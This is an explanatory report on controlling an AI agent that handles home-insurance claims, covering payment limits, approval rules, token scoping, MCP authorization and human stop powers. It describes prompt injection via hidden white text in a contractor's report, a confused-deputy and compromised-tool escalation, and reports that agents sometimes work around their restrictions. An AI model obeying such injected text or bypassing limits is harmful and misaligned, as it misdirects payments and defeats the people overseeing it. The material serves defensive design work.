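In 2012, Florida allowed computer systems to decide claims on insurance for phones and other portable electronics. Under Florida Senate's *Portable electronics insurance claims; exemption; licensure restriction* (2023), a "preprogrammed computer system" can take a claim to final resolution if a licensed adjuster who is an officer of a licensed company certifies that the system complies with the statute. North Carolina General Assembly's *Claims handling for portable consumer electronic devices* contains nearly the same provision. A licensed adjuster thus vouches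 for every decision the system makes. An agent that chooses its own steps probably isn't "preprogrammed" in the sense those legislators meant, and neither law covers home insurance. But a home insurer could copy the idea by having a licensed officer sign for each thing its agent is allowed to do.

### Grading the system, then the action

In his August 2026 talk to state regulators, recorded in the NAIC minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best proposed five factors for judging how much control an AI system needs. They are the importance of the decision, how much the system does on its own, whether the company can explain a result, how fast the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on a third party. Controls should get stronger as results become harder to explain or as any of the other four factors increases. How the system is used matters more than whether it is "predictive" or "agentic",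 so an agent may need less control when it makes narrowly defined changes to policies than when it pays claims.

The burst-pipe agent does badly on most of them. Its autonomy, its direct effect on customers and its photo model, which nobody can fully explain, already counted against it under EIOPA's Opinion. The photo model could also change overnight if its vendor updates it, and the insurer depends on two vendors whose systems it may not be able to test.

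Imsirovic gave no weights or cut-off points for the factors, and he said the talk didn't change AM Best's rating criteria. The factors help an insurer with forty AI systems decide which to worry about. They are less helpful for deciding what one agent may do, because the same agent takes harmless and serious actions within seconds of each other. A more useful guide for that decision is his remark that the level of approval should depend on the action, since looking up information differs from changing coverage or issuing a payment.

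The five considerations leave out how easily someone can undo an action, which Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov raised in the discussion. He compared a chatbot that gives a customer false information, which an employee can correct, with an agent that deletes the insurer's claims records to free up storage, from which the company might never recover. How easily an action can be undone should count for at least as much as how important it looks. The burst-pipe agent needs to read the policy database but not delete anything from it, so the insurer should not give it the ability to delete just because the same login includes it.

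### When a review is worth its cost

An insurer can decide which of an agent's actions need prior approval by comparing the cost of a review with the losses that the review prevents. If it required approval for every action, the agent would save adjusters little work beyond typing.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments of $6,100 each, and 20 of them (2%) are entirely wrong, perhaps because the policy had lapsed. Adjusters review all 1,000 and catch half the errors, which saves $61,000. If each review costs $40 in staff time, the reviews cost $40,000 in total, and the insurer is $21,000 better off. If the payments were $600 each, the same reviews would still cost $40,000 but save only $6,000, so it would be cheaper to accept the errors.

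In general, let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from one error and c the cost of one review. Prior approval pays when

p × d × L > c

For the $6,100 payment, 0.02 × 0.5 × $6,100 = $61, which exceeds $40. For the $600 payment, the result is $6. With these values of p, d and c, the break-even loss is $40 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = $4,000.

All these inputs are assumptions, and d is especially hard to measure. L also needs care, because it is the size of the error, not of the payment. If the agent's typical mistake is to estimate repairs a quarter too high, the loss on a $6,100 payment is about $1,200, and the review saves about $12. An insurer might then have a person check only whether the policy was in force and the claim was genuine, which takes less time than redoing the estimate. Still, $4,000 is a reasonable first limit for payments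 if the insurer can't yet tell which kind of error is more common.

The formula gives a bad answer for the mould deduction. If the agent wrongly refuses $1,800, the insurer saves $1,800, so counting only the insurer's money makes L negative and the formula never favours reviewing a refusal. L should include the homeowner's loss, but even then 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,800 is only $18, less than the cost of the review. The calculation favours review if the error rate for mould decisions is above about 4.4%, which is quite possible when a model has to tell mould from old water stains in a photograph. It also favours review if the insurer values a dollar lost by a household at somewhat more than two dollars of its own. Either assumption seems defensible, but the result depends so heavily on them that it would be more honest to require review of refusals as a matter of policy than to claim that the arithmetic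 justifies it.

The formula values each catch at L, which is too low when the same error keeps recurring. Suppose a vendor's update makes the photo model omit the cost of drying the walls from one estimate in ten, which underpays each of those customers by $600. If the agent handles 3,000 water claims a month, 300 households lose a total of $180,000 a month, though no single error is large enough to justify prior approval. The first adjuster who notices the omission can spare later customers the same loss, so that catch is worth far more than $600.

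Reviewing a random sample of claims is a cheap way to detect errors. If 10% of the month's 3,000 claims contain an error, and adjusters catch half the errors they see, each claim they review has a 5% chance of revealing one. Reviewing 30 claims would cost $1,200 and give them a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or nearly 80%, chance of finding at least one error. They would have to draw the sample throughout the month rather than at the end, and somebody would have to check whether any error they found was isolated or part of a pattern.

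A contractor who learns that the insurer pays claims below $4,000 without a human check has good reason to split a $6,100 bill into two invoices for $3,050. An agent could also split a payment innocently, by paying for the drying this week and the new floor next week. Applying the limit to the total for the claim, which is the California courts' solution, works in both cases.

A limit on each claim doesn't protect the insurer if fraudsters file many separate claims. If a ring submitted 1,000 false claims overnight for $3,900 each, every one would be under the limit and the agent might pay out $3.9 million by morning. A daily limit on total payments would reduce the loss. An insurer whose agent normally pays $200,000 a day could set a ceiling of $300,000, after which a person must approve every further payment. The agent could then pay at most 76 of the false claims without approval.

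Delegated authority has a precedent for this too. Lloyd's Market Association's *CoLead Binder Claims Market Guidance* (2025) recommends that when an outside administrator pays claims from a loss fund (insurers' money that it controls), the agreement should state the fund's level. Under the NAIC's model act, a managing general agent can keep no more than three months' estimated claims payments. Neither rule was designed for errors made overnight, but both limit how much can be paid out in error before someone has to ask for more money.

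Claims surge after a storm, so an agent with a daily ceiling on total payments would reach it when customers most need quick payment. A named manager should be able to raise the ceiling after briefly checking what is causing the surge. The ceiling also doesn't catch wrongful refusals, since no money leaves the company, so the insurer needs a separate count of refusals and deductions. If the agent usually proposes ten mould deductions a day and one morning proposes forty, a person should find out why before any of the letters go out.

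The formula leaves out the effect on training. If people see only claims above $4,000, new adjusters no longer get the small claims they used to learn from. Claims Journal's *The Adjuster's Year Ahead* (2026) describes how a first-year adjuster ten years ago would close 40 simple car-injury claims before handling a complicated one, and so learned what a normal claim looks like. An adjuster without that experience will probably catch fewer of the agent's errors, which lowers d. Letting trainees do the sampled reviews of small claims might replace some of the lost practice.

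### Decision rights for the burst-pipe claim

*From AI autonomy to accountable action*, by Deloitte's legal practice, advises companies to decide before launch which actions an agent can take automatically, which need approval and which it must escalate. The table sorts the actions in the burst-pipe claim this way, using the $4,000 limit. The last column names the role that answers for each action and can withdraw the agent's right to take it.

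| Action | What the agent may do | Accountable role |
|---|---|---|
| Read the policy and claim file | Act alone, with access only to the records this claim needs | Head of claims operations |
| Request documents from the homeowner | Act with sampled review; after two requests, a person looks at the file | Claims team leader |
| Estimate the repairs | Act with sampled review up to $4,000; prior approval above that, so an adjuster checks the $8,400 | Property claims manager |
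| Pay | Act with sampled review up to $4,000 in total per claim and within the daily total; prior approval above that, so an adjuster approves the $6,100 | Property claims manager |
| Refuse part of the claim | Prior approval at any amount, so an adjuster decides on the $1,800 | Head of claims |
| Refuse the whole claim | May not act; the agent passes the evidence to an adjuster without a recommendation | Head of claims |
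| Refer for fraud | Prior approval; an investigator must accept the referral before the insurer holds up payment | Head of the special investigation unit |
| Close the claim | Act with sampled review if the insurer has paid everything the customer asked for; may not act if any amount is refused or in dispute | Claims team leader |

The agent may make only a limited number of document requests because they can delay a payment as effectively as a refusal. A customer asked for a fourth photograph of the same wall may reasonably give up. A fraud referral leaves the homeowner without money for weeks, even though it may look like an internal matter, so an investigator should agree to it first.

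In the burst-pipe claim, three of the rows send the file to an adjuster, but one review can cover all three. The adjuster who opens the file to decide on the mould can also check the estimate and approve the $6,100, and the extra checks cost much less than $40 each. The insurer could still split the claim and pay the undisputed part first, but that payment would also have to wait for an adjuster's approval. To pay the $6,100 immediately, the insurer would have to raise the limit and accept the added risk.

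The accountable role in each row belongs to someone who can act on what they learn. An AI governance committee that meets monthly can't withdraw an agent's payment right between meetings. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, told the August meeting that agentic AI felt like having to supervise a "nonhuman employee". If so, an agent needs a particular supervisor for each kind of work, as a human employee would.

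### Should an agent be able to refuse a claim?

Insurers, vendors and legislators disagree most about the rows on refusal. Some think an agent should do tasks and leave every decision to people. Others would let it pay claims but not refuse them. A third group would let it do both within limits the insurer has tested.

The title of Davis (2026), *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, states the most cautious view. Green (2026), in *Claims AI’s safest first win*, similarly recommends using AI to gather evidence while people keep the decision. Sommerfeld (2026) gives a reason specific to property claims, arguing that software does well at structured, repeatable work such as intake and triage, but that assessing damage and checking estimates take context and experience. On that view, the burst-pipe agent shouldn't produce the $8,400 without an expert's check, let alone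 refuse part of it. The research firm Forrester, in *Agentic AI In Insurance*, also wants people to keep "material decisions" "for now".

Sedgwick (2026), a company that administers claims for insurers and employers, gives a shorter reason, that "accountability cannot be automated." That is true, but accountability requires a person to answer for the AI agent's decisions, not to make each one. An insurer already answers for decisions it never sees, because the NAIC's model act treats a managing general agent's acts as the insurer's own. Sommerfeld's argument is better because it concerns whether the software is good enough, though it could go out of date as the software improves.

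The rule "tasks, not decisions" is also hard to apply because some tasks settle much of the outcome, such as judging that the photographs are clear enough and nobody needs to visit the house. An insurer that bans agents from making decisions will probably stop them only from taking the last step.

Lemonade is the best-known proponent of letting agents pay claims but not refuse them. In a company blog post, Lemonade (2021) said it had never let AI reject claims automatically and promised it never would, because AI's outputs can vary and AI has shown biases against some communities. The company wrote the post in response to criticism of a tweet about how it analysed customers' videos, so the post is a public promise rather than evidence of what its systems do today. Its claims chief told Claims Journal (2025) that 55% of its claims were automated, though the figure doesn't show what "automated"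 covers. Hillary Cassel, who sponsored Florida's failed bill on human review, took the same position. Her bill would still have allowed AI to recommend denials, according to WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025).

The bias argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent that only pays can still treat people unequally by paying some customers within seconds and making others wait a fortnight for an adjuster. A better argument for this position is that overpayments and underpayments harm different people. When an agent pays too much, the insurer loses money it can afford to lose and has a strong incentive to find the fault. Underpayments harm customers, who may not know enough to object, and slightly improve the insurer's accounts, so someone has to make the insurer look for them.

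The word "refuse" needs a definition, though. Lemonade promised not to let AI "reject" claims, and it isn't clear whether paying $6,100 on an $8,400 estimate would count as a rejection. The Florida bill covered reductions, and any insurer that adopts the position should cover them too, or its agent could refuse most of a claim by paying a little of it.

Most arguments for letting agents both approve and refuse claims come from opponents of compulsory human review. AIF's *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026), from a Florida business lobby, argued that the bill's manual reviews and extra paperwork would reduce the efficiency AI is meant to provide, slow claims and raise costs. Insurance trade groups added that the law already requires fair claims handling. Neither argument shows that agents refuse claims accurately. Having people review only refusals would also limit the cost.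 If one claim in ten includes a refusal and each review costs $40, the average cost is $4 a claim.

Imsirovic makes a more principled version of this case, saying that agentic AI is "not automatically unacceptable" and that controls should grow with the stakes. Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, was also unwilling to rule it out. WUSF reported that he wanted insurers to disclose and audit their use of AI and to have someone on hand who understands the system, and that he left the rest to the legislature. The portable electronics laws show that a state can accept automated final decisions where the sums are small and the questions are simple.

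For home claims in 2026, letting the agent pay claims but not refuse them seems the best of the three options, as long as reductions count as refusals. Most customers get their money quickly, and people review the decisions the insurer has the least incentive to check. The agent could still make a few reductions alone, such as subtracting the $500 deductible, which requires no judgment from an adjuster.

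### Widening and withdrawing an agent's rights

An insurer shouldn't give the agent all the authority in the table on its first day. Forrester recommends three stages, which it calls crawl, walk and run. The agent first reduces manual work, then makes recommendations while people compare its answers with their own, and only later acts alone within narrow limits. For the burst-pipe agent, an adjuster could approve every payment at first. The agent could later pay claims of up to $1,000 alone, and the limit could rise to $4,000 if the results are good.

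The $4,000 limit assumed that the agent is wrong at most 2% of the time, so "good" here means an error rate no higher than that. If reviewers check 149 randomly chosen proposals between $1,000 and $4,000 and find no errors, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, because an agent with a 2% error rate would have just under a 5% chance (0.98¹⁴⁹) of getting all 149 right. But this assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, an agent that is wrong 2% of the time will appear to be wrong 1% of the time, and the insurer will need 299 clean cases to be equally confident. A better check is to have adjusters assess some claims before they see the agent's answer, so that they can't simply agree with it.

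A lack of complaints is poor evidence for raising the agent's limit. Customers the agent overpays don't complain, and most of those it underpays by $50 won't either.

This arithmetic also explains why a right to refuse is much harder to earn. If the agent proposes a mould deduction in one water claim out of fifty, the insurer has to process about 15,000 water claims to collect 300 deductions. A national insurer could do that, but a small one might need years, during which the vendor would probably replace the model several times and make the early results irrelevant.

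Withdrawing a right should take much less evidence than granting it. Imsirovic told regulators that monitoring ought to lead to actions such as changing a threshold, limiting a system's use or adding human review, and that a dashboard that never leads to any action is weak evidence of control. He also recommended deciding in advance which changes call for new tests. For the burst-pipe agent, these should include a vendor's update to the photo model. After an update, the property claims manager could again require approval before every payment until adjusters have checked a new sample. A managing general agent might contest a suspension like this, but an AI agent has no contract to defend, so caution only makes the insurer somewhat slower.

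The insurer also has to watch for changes it makes itself. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attempted cyberattacks. Raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) improved performance by 59% with no retraining. An insurer that gives its agent more computing time, a new tool or wider permissions may therefore have a different system, even if the model's name is the same. The approval should cover the whole arrangement and lapse when any important part of it changes.

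Rights also widen without anyone deciding to widen them. Imsirovic described how a pilot succeeds, more people start using the tool, and the company realises only later that the process around it never caught up. For example, an agent approved for burst pipes might end up handling roof leaks because a busy team leader found that it could. Deloitte suggests regular reviews, for example every quarter. A stricter version would give each right in the table an expiry date. Unless someone reviewed the evidence and renewed the right, the agent would go back to proposing payments for an adjuster to approve.

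## How are an agent's limits enforced across tools and APIs?

The quickest way to give the burst-pipe agent its $4,000 payment limit is to write it into the instructions given to the agent's language model. A good model will follow "never pay more than $4,000 on a claim without approval" nearly every time. But if it follows that instruction 999 times in 1,000 and handles 1,000 claims above the limit each day, the insurer will still make about one unauthorised payment a day.

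The model might misread the limit and, after forty pages of a contractor's report, apply the $4,000 to each payment instead of to the whole claim. It might also interpret the limit correctly but try to get around it to finish the claim. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve their objectives. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases the company had found.

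Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August 2026 after several incidents of this kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The technology news site DIGIT quotes the NCSC as telling companies "do not rely on prompting alone", meaning written instructions to the agent. Companies should add technical controls that work whatever the model does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls such controls deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer, however convincing the agent's reasons sound. Written instructions still help because an agent told its limit will make fewer requests that fail.

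### From identity to payment

The agent first needs its own identity, although sharing an adjuster's login would be less work. With a shared login, the agent would have all of the adjuster's rights, perhaps including a $25,000 payment limit, and the insurer's logs would record the agent's payments as the adjuster's. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys to prove its identity, and keeping a registry so that other systems can reject any agent that isn't on it. A separate identity also lets the insurer cut off the agent without locking out an adjuster.

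The agent then needs credentials, usually tokens, which are pieces of data that one program sends another to prove that it may do something. When the burst-pipe claim arrives, the insurer's own token service could give the agent a token for reading this homeowner's policy and claim file, valid for fifteen minutes. The agent would get a different token for sending photographs to the first vendor, and one for payments only when it was ready to pay. If it confused two customers called Garcia, the policy database would block access to the second customer's file. A thief who copied a token could use it only on this claim and for no more than fifteen minutes.

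Such a token limits which claim the agent can work on and what kind of action it can take, but usually not how much it can pay. To limit payments, the insurer needs a policy check, a program between the agent and its tools that compares each tool call with the decision-rights table and allows, refuses or holds it. The check has to run at every call. In a scenario the agencies describe, a customer-support agent checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

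For payments, the rule might look like this:

```
when the agent asks to pay AMOUNT to ACCOUNT on CLAIM:

  owed = estimate - deductible - already paid on CLAIM

  if the token has expired or doesn't cover payments on CLAIM:
      refuse

  else if an unused, unexpired approval exists for exactly
          this CLAIM, ACCOUNT and AMOUNT:
      mark the approval as used, then pay

  else if AMOUNT = owed
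          and ACCOUNT is the one on file for CLAIM
          and already paid on CLAIM + AMOUNT <= $4,000
          and paid today without approval + AMOUNT <= $300,000:
      pay

  else:
      hold the request for an adjuster
```

The check looks up the estimate and earlier payments in the insurer's own records, because figures supplied by the agent could repeat the agent's mistakes. It then subtracts the $500 deductible from the $8,400 estimate to get $7,900, which is $1,800 more than the $6,100 the agent asks to pay. A check that looked for refusals by name would miss this shortfall, because the agent only requests the payment and drafts a letter, and never sends a tool call refusing the $1,800. The rule also holds every first instalment, so an insurer that pays for repairs in stages would need an extra line for those.

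When the agent asks to pay the $6,100, its token is valid, but the check holds the request because nobody has approved the payment, the amount is less than the sum owed, and it is over $4,000. An adjuster then reviews the claim, the bank account, the amount and the mould deduction, and accepts them. The screen should show the details of the held request rather than the agent's summary. Otherwise, the adjuster might approve "payment to the homeowner" when the request contained somebody else's account number.

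The approval system now stores an approval for that claim, account and amount, valid for one payment within 24 hours. It adds a digital signature, a code computed from the approval's contents with a key that the agent doesn't have. If anyone changes a digit of the amount, the signature no longer matches. Banks in the EU apply a similar limit to online payments, where a customer's confirmation works only for that amount and payee.

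After the approval, the policy check treats the agent's next request as follows.

| Next request | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $6,100 to the approved account | Paid | Everything matches |
| $6,700 to the same account, because the contractor has added $600 of drying | Held | The adjuster never saw the extra $600 |
| $5,900 to the same account | Held | The deduction has grown from $1,800 to $2,000 |
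| $6,100 to a different account | Held | The payee has changed |
| $6,100 to the approved account a second time | Held | The first payment used up the approval |

The $5,900 payment is held, even though it is less than the adjuster allowed, because the adjuster also approved a refusal of a particular size, and paying less would increase the amount refused. The last row covers an ordinary technical fault. If the connection drops just after the money goes out, the agent may not know that it has paid and may try again.

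The policy check must also handle one payment at a time. Suppose the insurer owes $3,000 on another claim and the agent sends the same request twice at once. If two copies of the check look up the claim simultaneously, both will find that nothing has been paid, and the customer will get $6,000.

The payment system should have its own cap, in case the policy check is wrong. If a programmer confused dollars with cents, $6,100 could become $610,000. A payment system that accepts no more than $10,000 at a time under the agent's identity would stop that payment even if the policy check had approved it. An adjuster could enter the rare larger payment by hand. The payment system should also accept the agent's payments only through the policy check. If the agent can reach it by another route, such as a web page meant for employees, it can make payments that the policy check would have blocked.

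### Borrowed authority and the rules for tools

When an agent acts for a particular person, the insurer's systems have to determine whose limit applies. For example, an adjuster with a $25,000 limit might ask the agent to finish the burst-pipe file. Many companies use OAuth for this, a family of standards that lets a program act for someone without having their password. The person, or their employer's login system, permits the program to take certain actions, and an authorization server issues the program a token for those actions.

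One of these standards, token exchange, lets a program swap one token for another. The agent presents a token that represents the adjuster and a second that proves its own identity. It can get back a token that identifies the agent as acting for the adjuster, so the policy check can apply the lower of their two limits, $4,000. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the adjuster. The payment system then can't distinguish the agent from the adjuster, so the agent in effect has a $25,000 limit. An insurer should therefore configure its authorization server to issue only tokens that identify both in these exchanges.

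Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. The fraud-score vendor might run one, and the insurer might run others for its policy database and payments. MCP's current authorization rules appear to be those of July 2026, which WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) described as current in September.

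Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so an insurer can't assume that a vendor's server checks who is calling. A server that supports authorization over the web must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass them along. If a dishonest employee at the fraud-score vendor copied the agent's token, the insurer's payment server would reject it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision also ties an agent's registration details to the authorization server that issued them, which makes them harder to reuse elsewhere. These rules don't cover tools that run on the same computer as the agent. Those tools take their credentials from that computer's settings, so the insurer has to protect the settings separately.

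The rules also cover tokens that allow too little. Each token has scopes, short labels such as "files:read" for what it permits. When an agent with only that scope tries to change a file, the server should reply that "files:write" is needed as well. The agent's software can then request a new token. Under the rules, it should ask for the old scopes along with the new one so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. This is convenient for a programmer's assistant, but for the burst-pipe agent it would gradually undo the separation between reading a file and paying a claim, because each new token would permit everything the last one did and a little more.

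An insurer can prevent this by configuring its authorization server never to issue a token that allows both reading and paying. Software that acts on its own behalf rather than a user's may also stop when it lacks a scope, which seems the better default for an agent that pays claims. Having the right scopes doesn't establish that $6,100 is the right amount, so the insurer needs its own policy check as well as MCP's rules.

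### When one agent asks another

Suppose the insurer also has a customer-service agent, which can read claims but can't pay them. A caller asks it to resend a missing payment to a new bank account. It passes the request to the claims agent, which can pay claims and trusts messages from inside the company. Anyone who can persuade the service agent can therefore get a payment made, although nobody at the insurer decided to allow that. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program with more rights acts for someone with fewer.

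The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar scenario about purchasing. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains all the agent's rights, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alarm, because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

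To stop an agent from gaining rights by sending a request through another agent, the request should carry the identity of everyone it came through, and the policy check should permit only what all of them are allowed to do. The customer-service agent can't pay, so a payment request that it starts should go to a person, even if the claims agent forwards it. Under the token exchange standard, a token can list the earlier agents in a chain, but the list is only informational, and the receiving system is supposed to base its decision on the latest agent. The insurer's authorization server must therefore never issue a token that allows more than the one it replaces.

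The agencies also recommend preventing agents from changing their own rights. Any right one agent passes to another should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it, they add. Without an expiry time, a helper agent given payment rights for storm claims in March might still have them in November.

### Instructions hidden in a claim file

The claims agent also reads text from people outside the company, some of whom would gain from a payout. This exposes it to prompt injection. For example, a contractor's report could include a line in white type on a white page stating that an inspector has approved the claim and that payment should go to a new account. An adjuster wouldn't see the line, but the model would process it and might act on it.

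Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely solved by marking a customer's text as data so that the database never runs it as a command, but language models have no equivalent safeguard. In December 2025 the NCSC warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixable because models don't separate instructions from data, according to Particle.news' *UK Cyber Agency*. Telling the agent to ignore any instructions in a claimant's documents is worth doing, but the agent may fail to follow that instruction too.

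The insurer can instead limit what a hidden instruction can do by separating the reading of documents from the use of tools. A model with no tools reads the contractor's report and fills in a form with fixed fields for the date, the cause of the damage, the rooms affected and the price of each repair. Ordinary software rejects anything that doesn't fit, such as a sentence in the price field. The agent that can call tools receives only the completed form. An instruction in white type could still fool the first model, but that model can't issue payments.

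This doesn't stop a false figure. If the hidden line causes the first model to enter $12,000 of repairs instead of $8,400, the entry still passes because it is a valid number for that field. But contractors could inflate their bills before AI, and the insurer still has its usual defences, including the adjuster who reviews any estimate above $4,000.

Some requests in a file are genuine, such as a homeowner's letter asking the insurer to pay the contractor directly. An agent that treats the letter as data records a request to change the payee, and the insurer confirms it with the homeowner, preferably by calling a phone number it already had. Replies from vendors' tools need the same caution because they can also contain text that a model treats as an instruction.

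### More tools that can act

These precautions matter more as agents get more ways to act. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) studied the tools available to agents for the UK AI Security Institute, as part of its collaboration with the Bank of England. Stein searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Removing duplicates and entries that weren't servers left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and those that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

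Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of usage over those 16 months. Stein measured usage by downloads, which he could count for about a fifth of the servers. He counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, and couldn't see whether anyone then ran the tools. He also notes that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. The share probably did rise, but the 65% doesn't measure how much of their time agents spend acting.

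The number of servers with tools that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, according to the paper. The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives 46 for January 2025 and "over 1,200" for January 2026, the figures that AM Best's Imsirovic cited to regulators. The extra month probably explains most of the difference. Both sources count servers that anyone can download, many of them for cryptocurrency. They don't count the payments made or the private tools that insurers build for their own claims systems. But they show that developers no longer have to build the connection between an agent and a payment service themselves.

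Stein also found that general-purpose tools, such as one that operates a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein points out that narrow tools are easier to control. For example, a tool that only pays claims is easy to govern because every call includes an amount and a payee that the policy check can read. If the agent instead used a browser to log in to the payment system's web page and click "send", the policy check would receive only the click's position on the screen. The burst-pipe agent can do all seven of its steps with narrow tools, so the insurer has no good reason to give it a browser.

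Limiting the number of steps an agent can take is a poor substitute for limiting what it can do through its tools and APIs. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those running agents restricted them, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. A ten-step limit would still let the burst-pipe agent refuse $1,800 at its fourth step and pay at its seventh.

### What enforcement costs

Checking a tool call against a rule takes a fraction of a second, but waiting for a person can take days. If an adjuster approves the $6,100 on Friday afternoon and the contractor adds $600 of drying on Saturday, the homeowner may wait until Monday for a second approval. The insurer could reduce such delays by letting the adjuster approve a range, such as $6,100 to $6,500. The range should not go below the approved amount, because the agent could then increase the refusal by paying less. The extra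 $600 would still go back to the adjuster, since it brings the total to $6,700.

A policy check can also fail, and if it fails during a storm, the insurer must choose between paying claims unchecked and paying none. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to people. This is right for payments, but it only helps customers if enough adjusters are available and can pay claims without the agent.

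The insurer also has to keep the rules up to date. The table of decision rights has eight rows, and an insurer that sells three kinds of policy in twenty states could need up to 480 versions of those rows, although most would be identical. If the property claims manager lowers the payment limit to $1,000 after a vendor's update, the insurer has to update the policy check at once and the agent's instructions soon after. A mistake in a rule affects every claim the rule covers, so the insurer should test a new rule on last month's claims before using it, and have a second person approve any change that gives the agent more authority.

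Limits are harder to enforce in older insurance systems. Suppose a claims system from the 1990s has one shared account for all the programs that connect to it, so it can't distinguish the burst-pipe agent from the program that prints letters and gives both the same rights. Replacing the system could take years. In the meantime, the insurer can put a newer program, usually called a gateway, in front of it. The gateway holds the shared password without giving it to the agent, checks each caller's identity and rights, and forwards only the requests it allows.

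In this arrangement, the old system can't enforce a separate cap for the agent, so nothing else limits the agent's payments if the gateway makes a mistake. An insurer could restore a cap by using a separate bank account for claims the agent pays without approval and depositing $300,000 in it each morning. If the account has no overdraft, the bank will refuse further payments once the money runs out, even if the gateway has failed completely.

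The six cyber agencies would probably still object. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" for now, and a homeowner's claim file contains an address, bank details and photographs of the home's interior. A payment of a few hundred dollars might count as low-risk, but it is harder to argue that a $4,000 payment does. An insurer that can't yet separate the agent's rights from those of its other programs could follow the advice by giving the agent a copy of the one claim file it needs and no connection to the payment system. An adjuster would then enter the $6,100.

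## Who may override or stop an agent, and what happens then?

The policy check can hold the $6,100 for an adjuster, but it can't verify the $1,800 mould deduction. People have to correct that kind of mistake, and "human override" covers at least four ways of doing it. An adjuster can refuse to approve an action before it happens, or change a decision after the letter has gone out. Someone can put a single claim on hold while they investigate, or stop the agent for every customer at once. If an insurer gives all four powers to "the claims team", staff may not know who can switch the agent off in an emergency.

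### Who holds each power

The table gives one reasonable arrangement for a home or health insurer. The times are judgements, not legal limits.

| Power | Who should hold it | How fast it must work | Whose consent the holder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse approval before an action | The adjuster on the claim; a clinician if the question is whether treatment is necessary | Before the action takes effect, and within a working day | Nobody's |
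| Change a decision afterwards | An adjuster who didn't approve the original, or a supervisor if the sum is above the adjuster's limit; a clinician for treatment | Two working days for money; the same day if treatment or cover is at stake | Nobody's if the customer gains; a second reviewer's if the customer loses |
| Hold one case | Anyone who works on the file, including call-centre staff and compliance officers | Within seconds | Nobody's, but the hold expires after two working days unless an adjuster renews it |
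| Stop the agent for all cases | The operations duty manager or a compliance officer | Within a minute, at any hour | Nobody's to stop; two people's to restart |

Refusing approval leaves the claim without an outcome. If the adjuster only clicks "reject" on the $6,100, the agent will still be trying to settle the claim and may propose $6,000. The screen should therefore require the adjuster either to enter the right amount or to take the file away from the agent.

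Call-centre staff need the power to hold a case because they are often the first to hear that something is wrong. They can use it without knowing whether the homeowner is right about the mould. Delaying the refusal letter does the homeowner no harm, but the hold should expire because delaying the $6,100 payment leaves them with wet walls and no money.

The operations duty manager is on call at all hours to keep the company's systems running and work moving, so they may be reluctant to stop the agent. A compliance officer, who checks that the company follows the law, should be able to stop it without asking the duty manager. Restarting the agent should be harder and require two people to agree, one of them from outside the department whose backlog grows while the agent is stopped.

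Adjusters will usually see a fault before either of these people does. In Toyota's factories, any worker can pull a cord when something looks wrong. A team leader comes over, and the line stops if the leader can't fix the problem before the car reaches the next station. An insurer could similarly let any adjuster request that the agent be stopped, with the stop taking effect in fifteen minutes unless the duty manager cancels it and writes down why.

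### Connecticut's proposal and the EU's Article 14

On 4 December 2026, Rodriguez reported that Connecticut's insurance department had proposed ongoing testing of the AI that insurers use in underwriting and claims. Insurers would also need "mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions". The proposal is not yet binding.

An agent that tries to pay $6,100 without the approval it needs is plainly taking an "unauthorized" action, and the policy check halts it. The mould refusal was authorised but wrong, because the agent had permission to propose the deduction and an adjuster accepted it. A duty limited to unauthorised actions might therefore not require the insurer to be able to stop hundreds of similar refusals. The testing duty could do more about them, since a test on photographs of known stains and known mould might reveal the error.

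"Testing" also needs a definition. Joshua Hershman, the state's insurance commissioner, discussed the problem in a July podcast from the insurance software company Zinnia. The show notes list the word's ambiguity among the things he thinks leave insurers "frozen" (Zinnia, 2026). A rule on ongoing testing will help insurers only if it makes clear what to test and how often.

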